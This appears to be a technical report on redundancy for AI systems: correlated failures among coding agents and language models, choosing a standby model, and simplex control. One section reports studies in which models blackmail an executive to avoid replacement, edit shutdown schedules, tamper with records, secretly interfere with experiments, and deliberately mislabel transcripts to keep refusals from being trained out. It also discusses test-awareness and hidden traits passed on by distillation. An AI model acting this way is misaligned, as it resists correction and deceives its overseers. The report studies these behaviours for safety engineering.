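Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that the money for three versions would not be better spent on one, even though the versions' failures are dependent. Hatton argued that voting among versions of ordinary quality adds more reliability than the best available methods can add to a single version, and that this advantage grows as the versions improve.

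In Knight and Leveson's data, an average version fails 698 times in a million inputs and an average trio about 37 times, or 19 times less often. Whether a trio is better than spending the same money on one version depends on how good that version would be. The best 15 of the 27 versions fail only 31 times on average, so one version from a process that reliably produced programs that good would fail slightly less often than the average trio drawn from all 27.

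Littlewood and colleagues object to Hatton's claim that the advantage of voting keeps growing. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time. The advantage fell from 19 times to 11 after the first removal, and to 7 after the fourth. It then rose unevenly, reaching 92 after 15 removals, which on the whole supports Hatton. The NASA data, which they split by how many sensors had failed, suggest the opposite.

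| Sensors failed before the run / during it | Failures per million inputs, average single version | Improvement from a three-version vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 38 | 2.1 times |
| 0 / 0 | 73 | 4.3 times |
| 2 / 0 | 83 | 4.9 times |
| 0 / 1 | 472 | 3.4 times |
| 1 / 1 | 6,387 | 64 times |
| 2 / 1 | 28,928 | 12 times |

Voting helped least in the conditions where single versions were already reliable. This does not directly test how the benefit changes as programming improves, because reliability here varied with the operating conditions, and Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer that question. In their preliminary modelling, the dependence between versions' failures could rise or fall as the versions improve. A benefit measured on one generation of a system may therefore not carry over to a better one.

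### The repeat with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) to make 69 configurations. These used five coding tools: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode. Each configuration was asked to write one program. Twelve never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the 200-case acceptance test. The other 48 programs were then tested on a million random inputs.

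| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per version | 698 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote | 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but voting cut the agents' failures by only a factor of three, compared with a factor of 19 for the students.

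The number of joint failures suggests the opposite, since it is 3.7 times what would be expected if versions failed independently for the agents, and ten times for the students. But this number counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or 18 do. The published totals for the agents are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on another ten. The worst version also inflates the expected number, because a program that fails often will fail on some of the same inputs as others by chance. Without it, independence predicts about 31 joint failures, while the observed number is still 429, or 14 times as many.

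Most of the shared failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), for example, lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit on the radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

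Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 87 pairs of versions from different coding tools, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's tool, failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems to put too much blame on the specification for the circle mistake, because the requirement was clear and the models solved a different problem. Their explanation better fits another fault, which arises because the specification does not say which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle a program should use. Under the prescribed rounding rule, the two can give different answers in very close cases. Rewording the specification could fix that ambiguity, while catching the circle mistake calls for a test that includes three points nearly in a line.

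Much of the threefold improvement that Ron and colleagues found across all 17,296 possible trios depends on one bad program. The 48 versions failed about 18,600 times in all, and the worst accounted for 10,469 of those failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, and trios drawn from them averaged about 123. Voting cut failures by 66% when the pool included the worst program, but by only about 29% when it was left out.

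More testing would have dealt with that program with less effort than voting. It fails on about 1% of inputs, so it had only a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, and another 500 would have had a 99.5% chance of exposing it. Voting still helps protect against a bad program that nobody has spotted, since no trio of programs failed on more than 419 inputs.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification can't show how typical any of this is. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, attempted each problem five times in each combination of five languages and three prompt styles. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest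 on about 30 tests per problem, including about 20 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

They wanted to know how much of the benefit that independent failures would bring a vote actually delivers. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, requires three quantities for each group of programs:

1. The average reliability of the members on their own, where a program scores 1 if it passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise.
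2. The reliability that a vote would have if the members failed independently. The calculation takes the share of tests that each member fails, finds the chance that a majority passes any one test, and raises it to the power of the number of tests.
3. The actual result of the vote, again 1 or 0.

Effectiveness is the actual gain over the members' average, divided by the gain that independence would give. Nogueira and colleagues add up each gain separately over many groups before dividing.

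Suppose three programs each fail one test out of 30. None of them is fully correct, so their average reliability is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability 0.9967, and all 30 with probability 0.9967³⁰, or about 0.91. The actual vote scores 1 if the three failures fall on different tests, because a majority then passes every test, and 0 if at least two fall on the same test. An effectiveness of 1 over many such groups would mean that the programs fail together no more than they would by chance.

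The measured effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The independent baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from ordinary variation in difficulty and not from anything peculiar to AI models, though a designer loses the benefit whatever the cause.

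Using different models mattered most. Groups of three programs from a single model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups from at least two models. Groups of five from a single model had an effectiveness of 0.24. Changing the programming language helped a little (0.44 instead of 0.37), and changing the prompt barely helped (0.44 instead of 0.41), even though one of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution. Some pairs of models did much better than others. Groups of three from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59.

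Programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases. The average overlap score, in standard deviations above chance, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of the difference arises because there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and the same degree of correlation gives a higher score when there are more tests. This alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.0. The remaining difference is small, but it should still worry a designer, because a primary that is usually right will probably fail mostly on unusual inputs.

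No combination of models beat the best single model, a less encouraging result than Hatton's on the same question. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues advise measuring the strongest single model before paying for a group. Their study leaves out the largest models. It also uses short, unambiguous problems with one correct answer, which they regard as the best case for independence. Groups would probably do worse on long agent jobs with vaguer instructions.

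### What changes when the second system is a standby

The voting results also put bounds on how often a standby replacement would fail when the primary does. Of three versions drawn at random, one can serve as the primary and another as its replacement. If those two fail together, the vote fails, so they fail together at most as often as the vote fails. The vote fails only when at least one of the three pairs fails together, so on average a pair fails together at least a third as often as the vote fails. If voting cuts failures by a factor of R, the replacement therefore fails in between 1/(3R) and 1/R of the cases where the primary fails.

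| Versions | Improvement from voting (R) | Share of the primary's failures on which a random replacement also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Knight and Leveson | 19 | 2% to 5% |
| NASA, most reliable conditions | 2.1 | 16% to 47% |
| Hong Kong students | about 460 | 0.07% to 0.2% |
| Coding agents, Ron and colleagues | 3.0 | 11% to 34% |
| Coding agents without the worst version | 1.4 | 24% to 71% |

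For Knight and Leveson's programs, the conditional rate is at least 25 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, so a safety case that assumed independence and multiplied the two failure rates would have been badly wrong. The experiment is only a weak argument against having a replacement, though, because the replacement would have given the right answer in at least 94 of every 100 cases where the monitor caught a failure.

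These are averages over random pairs, and the result can depend heavily on which program is the primary. Judging by Ron and colleagues' totals, a random replacement for the worst program would fail on only about 1.4% of that program's failures, because most of them are peculiar to it. If the primary's only fault were the circle mistake, a random replacement would fail on 36% of the primary's failures, because 17 of the other 47 programs share that mistake. A replacement from Codex would have fixed all of them. A designer could have learned this in advance from a few tests with three points nearly in a line, but not from a vendor's name or an average score.

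A standby can also use a right answer that a vote would reject. On the 419 inputs where 18 of the agents' programs failed, about 85% of the failing trios contained one program with the right answer, which the other two outvoted. In a standby arrangement, that program could have supplied the answer if a monitor had recognised that the primary's was wrong. Part of the difficulty therefore shifts from having a correct replacement to detecting the primary's error.

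For the same reason, a standby could still help even though no combination beat the best single model. Two weaker programs can overrule the strongest one in a vote, but a standby takes over from the strongest model only when a monitor raises an alarm. It can then do harm only if the alarm was false or if it makes a real failure worse. If GPT-OSS fails on 2% of problems and a second model solves half of those, a perfect monitor would raise reliability from 0.98 to 0.99.

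Choosing that second model by its record on the primary's known failures is sensible, but the record has to be long enough. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed. Most of them had made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were laid out. Their failures still looked diverse, because the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. If only a few failures are recorded, a replacement with the same misunderstanding could easily pass all of them and still fail on a new grid.

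## Choosing a second AI model that fails differently

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives only modest support to the idea that a replacement model bought from another company, with its own engineers, code and training runs, will fail on different inputs. Models from different developers get many of the same questions wrong. The overlap in their misbehaviour is less predictable, partly because some models misbehave hundreds of times as often as others.

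### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. The data included 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%.

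Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the models agreed 42.3% of the time.

Kim's 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a correlation coefficient, and it does not mean that a replacement would fail on 60% of the primary's failures. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 questions, and they might give the same wrong answer on 24 of those. If they fail on the same 200 questions, they might give the same wrong answer on 120. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but the correlation between failures is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The figure matters most for a monitor that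 compares two models' answers, because the monitor can't detect an error when both answers are wrong in the same way.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive. Such an option can produce the same error in models that have nothing else in common.

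Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. On Helm, a pair's agreement rose by 2.2 percentage points if the models had the same developer, and by 13.5 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same rise in accuracy added only 5 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6). Accurate models may agree more partly because their few remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

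Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity score, called CAPA, that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair. If both models are right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

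Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. This makes it harder to choose a fallback for a strong model, because the replacement usually has to be strong too, and strong models make the most similar mistakes.

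### How much a different developer helps

A designer needs the ordinary correlation between failures to estimate a conditional failure rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures this correlation for 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures it for 15 open models from five families. It uses probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text.

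| Study and task | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, judging labels for products | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A different developer lowers the correlation in every row, but never close to zero. Correlations also vary widely between pairs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, whose panel covers seven developers, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step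 by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The right answer is defined as the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

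A lower correlation does not necessarily mean many fewer joint failures. For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation r, Gorbett and colleagues write:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In their data, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families contain just one model each, and those models are weaker than average, which makes the cross-family pairs look worse. Even without those two models, pairing across families lowered the share by at most about one percentage point, while the share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

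Dividing the formula by p₁ gives the replacement's conditional failure rate:

f = p₂ + r√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁)

The table applies it to a primary that fails on 10% of inputs, using Gorbett's average correlations.

| Candidate | Failure rate | Correlation with the primary | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally good | 10% | 0.36 | 42% |
| Different family, equally good | 10% | 0.26 | 33% |
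| Different family, weaker | 20% | 0.26 | 51% |
| Different family, better | 5% | 0.26 | 22% |

Switching to another developer's model helps if it is about as good as the old one, but not if it is much weaker. The measured overlap in errors is even larger than in these examples. On false claims, the more accurate of Gorbett's two probes shared an average of about 60% of its errors with the other.

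### Failures that no available model can fix

If one replacement fails on so many of the same inputs, a designer might line up several. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate a limit on what combining many models can achieve for yes-or-no questions. In their mathematical model, each AI model has a hidden score on every question and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models and represents how easy the question is. The rest is separate luck. Adding models averages out the luck but leaves the common part, so the error rate never falls below:

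error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r)

Here p is the error rate of each model, r is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. On medical exam questions the average correlation was 0.55. At that level, an unlimited number of models that are each wrong 10% of the time would still be wrong 4.2% of the time, even with the best possible way of combining them. On film reviews the correlation was 0.90, which gives a floor of 8.8%. (Hidden scores correlate more strongly than the failures themselves, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier table. On Chen's maths problems the two correlations were 0.78 and 0.53.)

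Chen argues that this kind of statistical model underestimates how often all the AI models in a pool fail together. When 67 AI models attempted the same 330 maths problems, every one of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few may have faulty answer keys. Turkmen and colleagues found that predictions matched the data well for 12 AI models, which is compatible with Chen's finding that the gap widens as the pool grows.

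Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all inputs, and there are four equally common kinds of input. All three might fail on the first kind, with a different one failing alone on each of the others. Or none might fail on the first kind, with a different pair failing on each of the others. Every pair fails together on a quarter of the inputs in both cases, but all three fail together on a quarter in the first case and never in the second. With only a primary model and one replacement, the two failure rates and the correlation determine the joint failure rate exactly.

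A designer with test results for a pool of models can count the best model's failures that no other model in the pool could have fixed.

| Questions | Best model wrong | All 15 models wrong | Share of the best model's failures that no other model could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 7.7% | 3.3% | 43% |
| Chen, hard exam questions | 15.0% | 3.0% | 20% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 9.5% | 1.6% | 17% |

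For most of the questions that the best model got wrong, at least one other model had the right answer, so replacement could help a great deal in principle, but it is hard to know which model to use. Chen tried four automatic methods of picking a model for each question on the mixed benchmarks, and none did much better than always using the best one. One method asked GPT-5-mini to choose, given the question and a description of each model's strengths, and it picked the best overall model every time. Unless the type of task clearly favors one model, it is probably better to fix one replacement in advance than to choose a new one after each alarm.

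### Do models misbehave in the same situations?

Researchers have mostly published how often each model misbehaves, and seldom how often two models misbehave in the same situation. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic ran its scenarios on 16 models from several developers. According to the news site iAfrica, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek R1 in 79%. Gemini would therefore have been almost useless as a fallback for Claude in that situation.

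Rates like these can change within a year. *From 8B to Frontier* extended the tests to 22 models from nine developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely fixed the behaviour in models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) ran ten models through 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. In each scenario, the model discovers a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and a chance to counter it, such as by editing the calendar entry for the shutdown review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the harmful option in 0.2% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7.0%, GPT-5.4 in 12.5%, DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%, Grok 4.20 in 36.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1%.

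With differences this large, the correlation sometimes hardly matters, because two models can't both misbehave more often than the better-behaved one does. If GPT-5.4 is the primary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 can share at most 0.2 / 12.5, or about 2%, of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour on these scenarios. The limit is 34% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The averages set no limit for models that misbehave more often than GPT-5.4.

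A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because recent models often recognise that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition, its blackmail rate in Anthropic's original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

The models in *AM-Bench* misbehaved in similar ways but for somewhat different reasons. Threats to a model's existence or goals tended to provoke the most misbehaviour, but no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. When the researchers removed the threat and left only the opportunity, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 misbehaved at similar rates, in 34.5% and 31.2% of runs. With only the threat, Gemini misbehaved in 34.9% of runs and Grok in 9.5%. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) likewise found that the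 type of misbehaviour depends on the model family.

Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario and give its rate in each, which allows a rough case-by-case comparison. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment at an AI lab and may interfere with it without permission, openly or secretly. In another, the founder of a failed start-up asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment, and the agent may tamper with company records.

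Suppose the two scenarios are equally common and the primary is Grok 4.3, which interfered in 3 of 20 runs and tampered in 19 of 20. Most cases that reach the replacement will then be fraud cases. The last column is the product of the two models' rates in each scenario, averaged across the scenarios and divided by Grok's average rate.

| Replacement for Grok 4.3 | Interferes with the experiment | Tampers with records | Average | Rate on the cases where Grok misbehaved |
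|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 50% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 70% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 70% | 92% |

Gemini misbehaves more often than GPT-5.5 on average, but it would repeat fewer of Grok's failures than GPT-5.5 would. DeepSeek would repeat nearly all of them, even though a different company built it. Two scenarios are far too few for choosing a model, and Lynch and colleagues warn that they developed the scenarios against particular models, which distorts comparisons between developers. The rates also don't measure severity. Gemini interfered in secret in 11 of its 20 runs, while GPT-5.5 always told the team what it had done.

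One failure in the same study split clearly by developer. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, while four models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. When the prompt applied the training penalty to the "compliant" label instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, so its answers depended on the stated consequence. The transcripts involve values that Claude models are especially likely to defend, and other model families may have equivalent failures that nobody has looked for. A designer who used Claude for the primary, the monitor and the replacement could find that all three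 share an objection to an instruction.

### Where the resemblance comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an error that is common on the web can reach all of them. They also use similar methods to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Goel and colleagues found that better models were more similar to one another, and that this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Their early results also suggest that an unusual architecture may not be enough to restore diversity. This evidence is correlational, and nobody has trained otherwise identical models with and without each shared factor to see which one matters.

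Two models can also be related more directly. Developers may have built both by further training the same base model, so that both started from the same weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Or a developer may have trained one on the other's outputs, which is called distillation, and the two need not share any weights. Some small models that DeepSeek released in 2025 are related to other models in both ways, because DeepSeek made them by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on outputs from its own R1. Such a model is a questionable replacement for Llama, Qwen or R1.

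A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning*, suggests that distillation passes on hidden bad habits mainly between models that share a base model, which would limit their spread from one company's models to another's. The team told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Other traits passed the same way, including a tendency to give harmful answers. When the student had a different base model from the teacher, the hidden trait generally did not transfer.

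This has a mathematical explanation. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how a model's output on some input responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output differs from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small training step towards the teacher's output moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals the squared length of JΔ and so can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore never moves the student away from Δ, and usually moves it closer. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because J differs between them.

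A replacement model with different starting weights has some protection against traits hidden in unrelated data, but not against habits that are visible in the training text. If a teacher model's transcripts show an agent working around obstacles, any student model trained on them can learn to do the same.

### Checking whether two models are related

If the weights of both models are available, a statistical test can detect a common ancestor. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the order of the units inside a network layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any order. If two models started independently, the 50th unit in one is no more likely to match the 50th unit in the other than to match any other unit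 in that layer. Units in the same position tend to match when the models share an ancestor.

The test makes, say, 99 shuffled copies of one model and measures how similar each copy's weights are to the other model's. If the original is more similar than all 99 copies, the chance of that happening with independently started models is 1 in 100. Zhu and colleagues tried tests of this kind on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a test that works when the models have different architectures.

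"Independent" here means only that the two models began from separately drawn random weights. The test is valid whatever data the developers used, so it can't detect shared data or distillation. Two models can pass it and still make many of the same mistakes.

The weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so outsiders have to compare outputs. They can send two models the same prompts and check whether the answers match more often than those of models known to be unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on Helm, or roughly 3,100, and gave different answers to only about four of those. The researchers knew of no public link between the models. Matching outputs can't prove how two models are related, but a designer should not use one of these as a backup for the other.

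### A procedure for choosing the pair

Accuracy and difference both matter when choosing a second model. Turkmen and colleagues compared ways of choosing models for a panel that answers medical questions. Picking the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%. A method that penalised similar answers chose, as its third model, one that was right only 67% of the time, and the panel's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The best method added whichever model contributed the most new information about the right answer, and reached 16.3% with five models. The equivalent for choosing a standby is to measure how many of the primary model's failures each candidate can fix.

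1. Check the ancestry of each candidate. Use a weight test if both models are open, and otherwise ask the developers about base models and distillation and compare outputs. If the main worry is a tendency that the primary learned in training, reject any candidate with the same base model. If the worry is ordinary mistakes, treat shared ancestry as a warning and let the measurements decide.
2. Collect cases where the primary failed, including several kinds of misbehaviour as well as mistakes. Use people or automatic tests to decide what counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared errors as correct. A judge like that would hide the very overlap that the designer is trying to measure.
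3. Run every candidate on those cases, repeating each misbehaviour scenario, since the same model may behave well in one run and badly in the next. Also run the candidates on ordinary cases that the primary handled correctly.
4. Calculate each candidate's conditional failure rate, separately for each serious kind of failure. A low overall rate can hide a candidate that repeats the primary's worst behaviour every time.
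5. Among the candidates with low conditional failure rates, work out which does best once false alarms are included.

The last step can change which candidate is the better choice. In the earlier example, the primary fails on 1% of inputs, and the monitor catches 90% of those failures and flags 2% of the correct results. Suppose candidate A fails on 30% of the primary's failures and on 1% of the inputs the primary gets right. For candidate B, the rates are 20% and 8%. In 10,000 jobs, A produces 27 wrong results after real alarms and 2 after false ones, while B produces 18 and 16. B is better at fixing the primary's failures, but A gives fewer wrong results overall, 29 against 34. If the monitor raised half as many false alarms, B would be the better choice.

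## Using a simple controller as the replacement

Nobody can prove in advance how a second AI model will behave on a new input, so a designer who uses one as the replacement has to rely on tests. A simple controller can be small enough for engineers to prove what it will do. It usually doesn't finish the job, but if it has no faults, it can't fail on any input, including those that are hard for the primary model.

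### How a simplex system decides when to switch

The usual reference for the simplex architecture is Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the design as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the architecture's original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while it was running.

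The design depends on recoverable states, which are states from which the trusted controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the set of these states the recoverable region and define it by two conditions: it contains no unsafe state, and whenever the trusted controller acts from inside it, the next state is also inside it. So if the trusted controller takes over anywhere in the region, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

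A state can be safe without being recoverable. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can't stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable region, well before anything has gone wrong. Each decision works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out whether the command could take the system out of the recoverable region before the next decision.
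3. If it could not, the system carries out the command.
4. If it could, the monitor discards the command and the trusted controller takes over while the system is still inside the region.

In Sha's version of the rule, the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s and its trusted controller does nothing except brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so it needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop.

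The monitor decides every 0.1 s, and until it switches, the untrusted controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In 0.1 s the vehicle could cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.2²/10, or 40.8 m. The vehicle needs 42.8 m in total, so the monitor must switch if the nearest obstacle is closer than that.

| Time before braking starts | Speed when braking starts | Distance needed |
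|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 20.2 m/s | 42.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 21.0 m/s | 54.4 m |
| 0.6 s (alarm half a second late) | 21.2 m/s | 57.3 m |

If the designer sets the threshold at 42.8 m but braking starts 0.5 s after the vehicle crosses it, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). Timing is easy to overlook, and Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for getting the system back on course.

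A monitor that examines the proposed command can be less cautious than one that always assumes the worst. If the untrusted controller proposes to hold its speed, the vehicle needs only 42 m. The difference is small here, but with one decision per second the vehicle needs 69.4 m in the worst case and 60 m at steady speed. When the effect of a command is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the system might reach by the next decision and switch if any is unrecoverable.

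The guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are accurate. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², it needs 53 m to stop, so a monitor with a 42.8 m threshold will switch too late even though its program contains no mistake.

The trusted controller's ability also limits what the primary may do. A car with weak brakes has to keep further from obstacles, however skilful its main driving software. Sha notes that the Boeing 777's advanced controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that its 747-based backup can handle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to loosen this limit by using several trusted controllers. They analyse each one in advance, then construct the safe region to suit the robot's current situation while it is running. Their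 system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the primary was a controller trained by imitation.

### Measuring the distance

The braking rule works only if the monitor has the obstacle's correct location. On a road, finding that location usually requires interpreting camera images or other sensor data, which is hard to do without AI. If the primary and the monitor use the same network to detect obstacles, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses, and the proof about the brakes won't help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the architecture to perception, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures.

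Carmakers have begun to sell designs of this kind. NVIDIA says its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an AI system that does the core driving with a classical safety system that adds redundancy and guardrails. It says the classical system does its own perception and planning. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) also mentions a "policy and safety evaluator", which presumably chooses between the two. These accounts are product descriptions, not test results.

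### Neural Simplex: retraining the primary and handing back control

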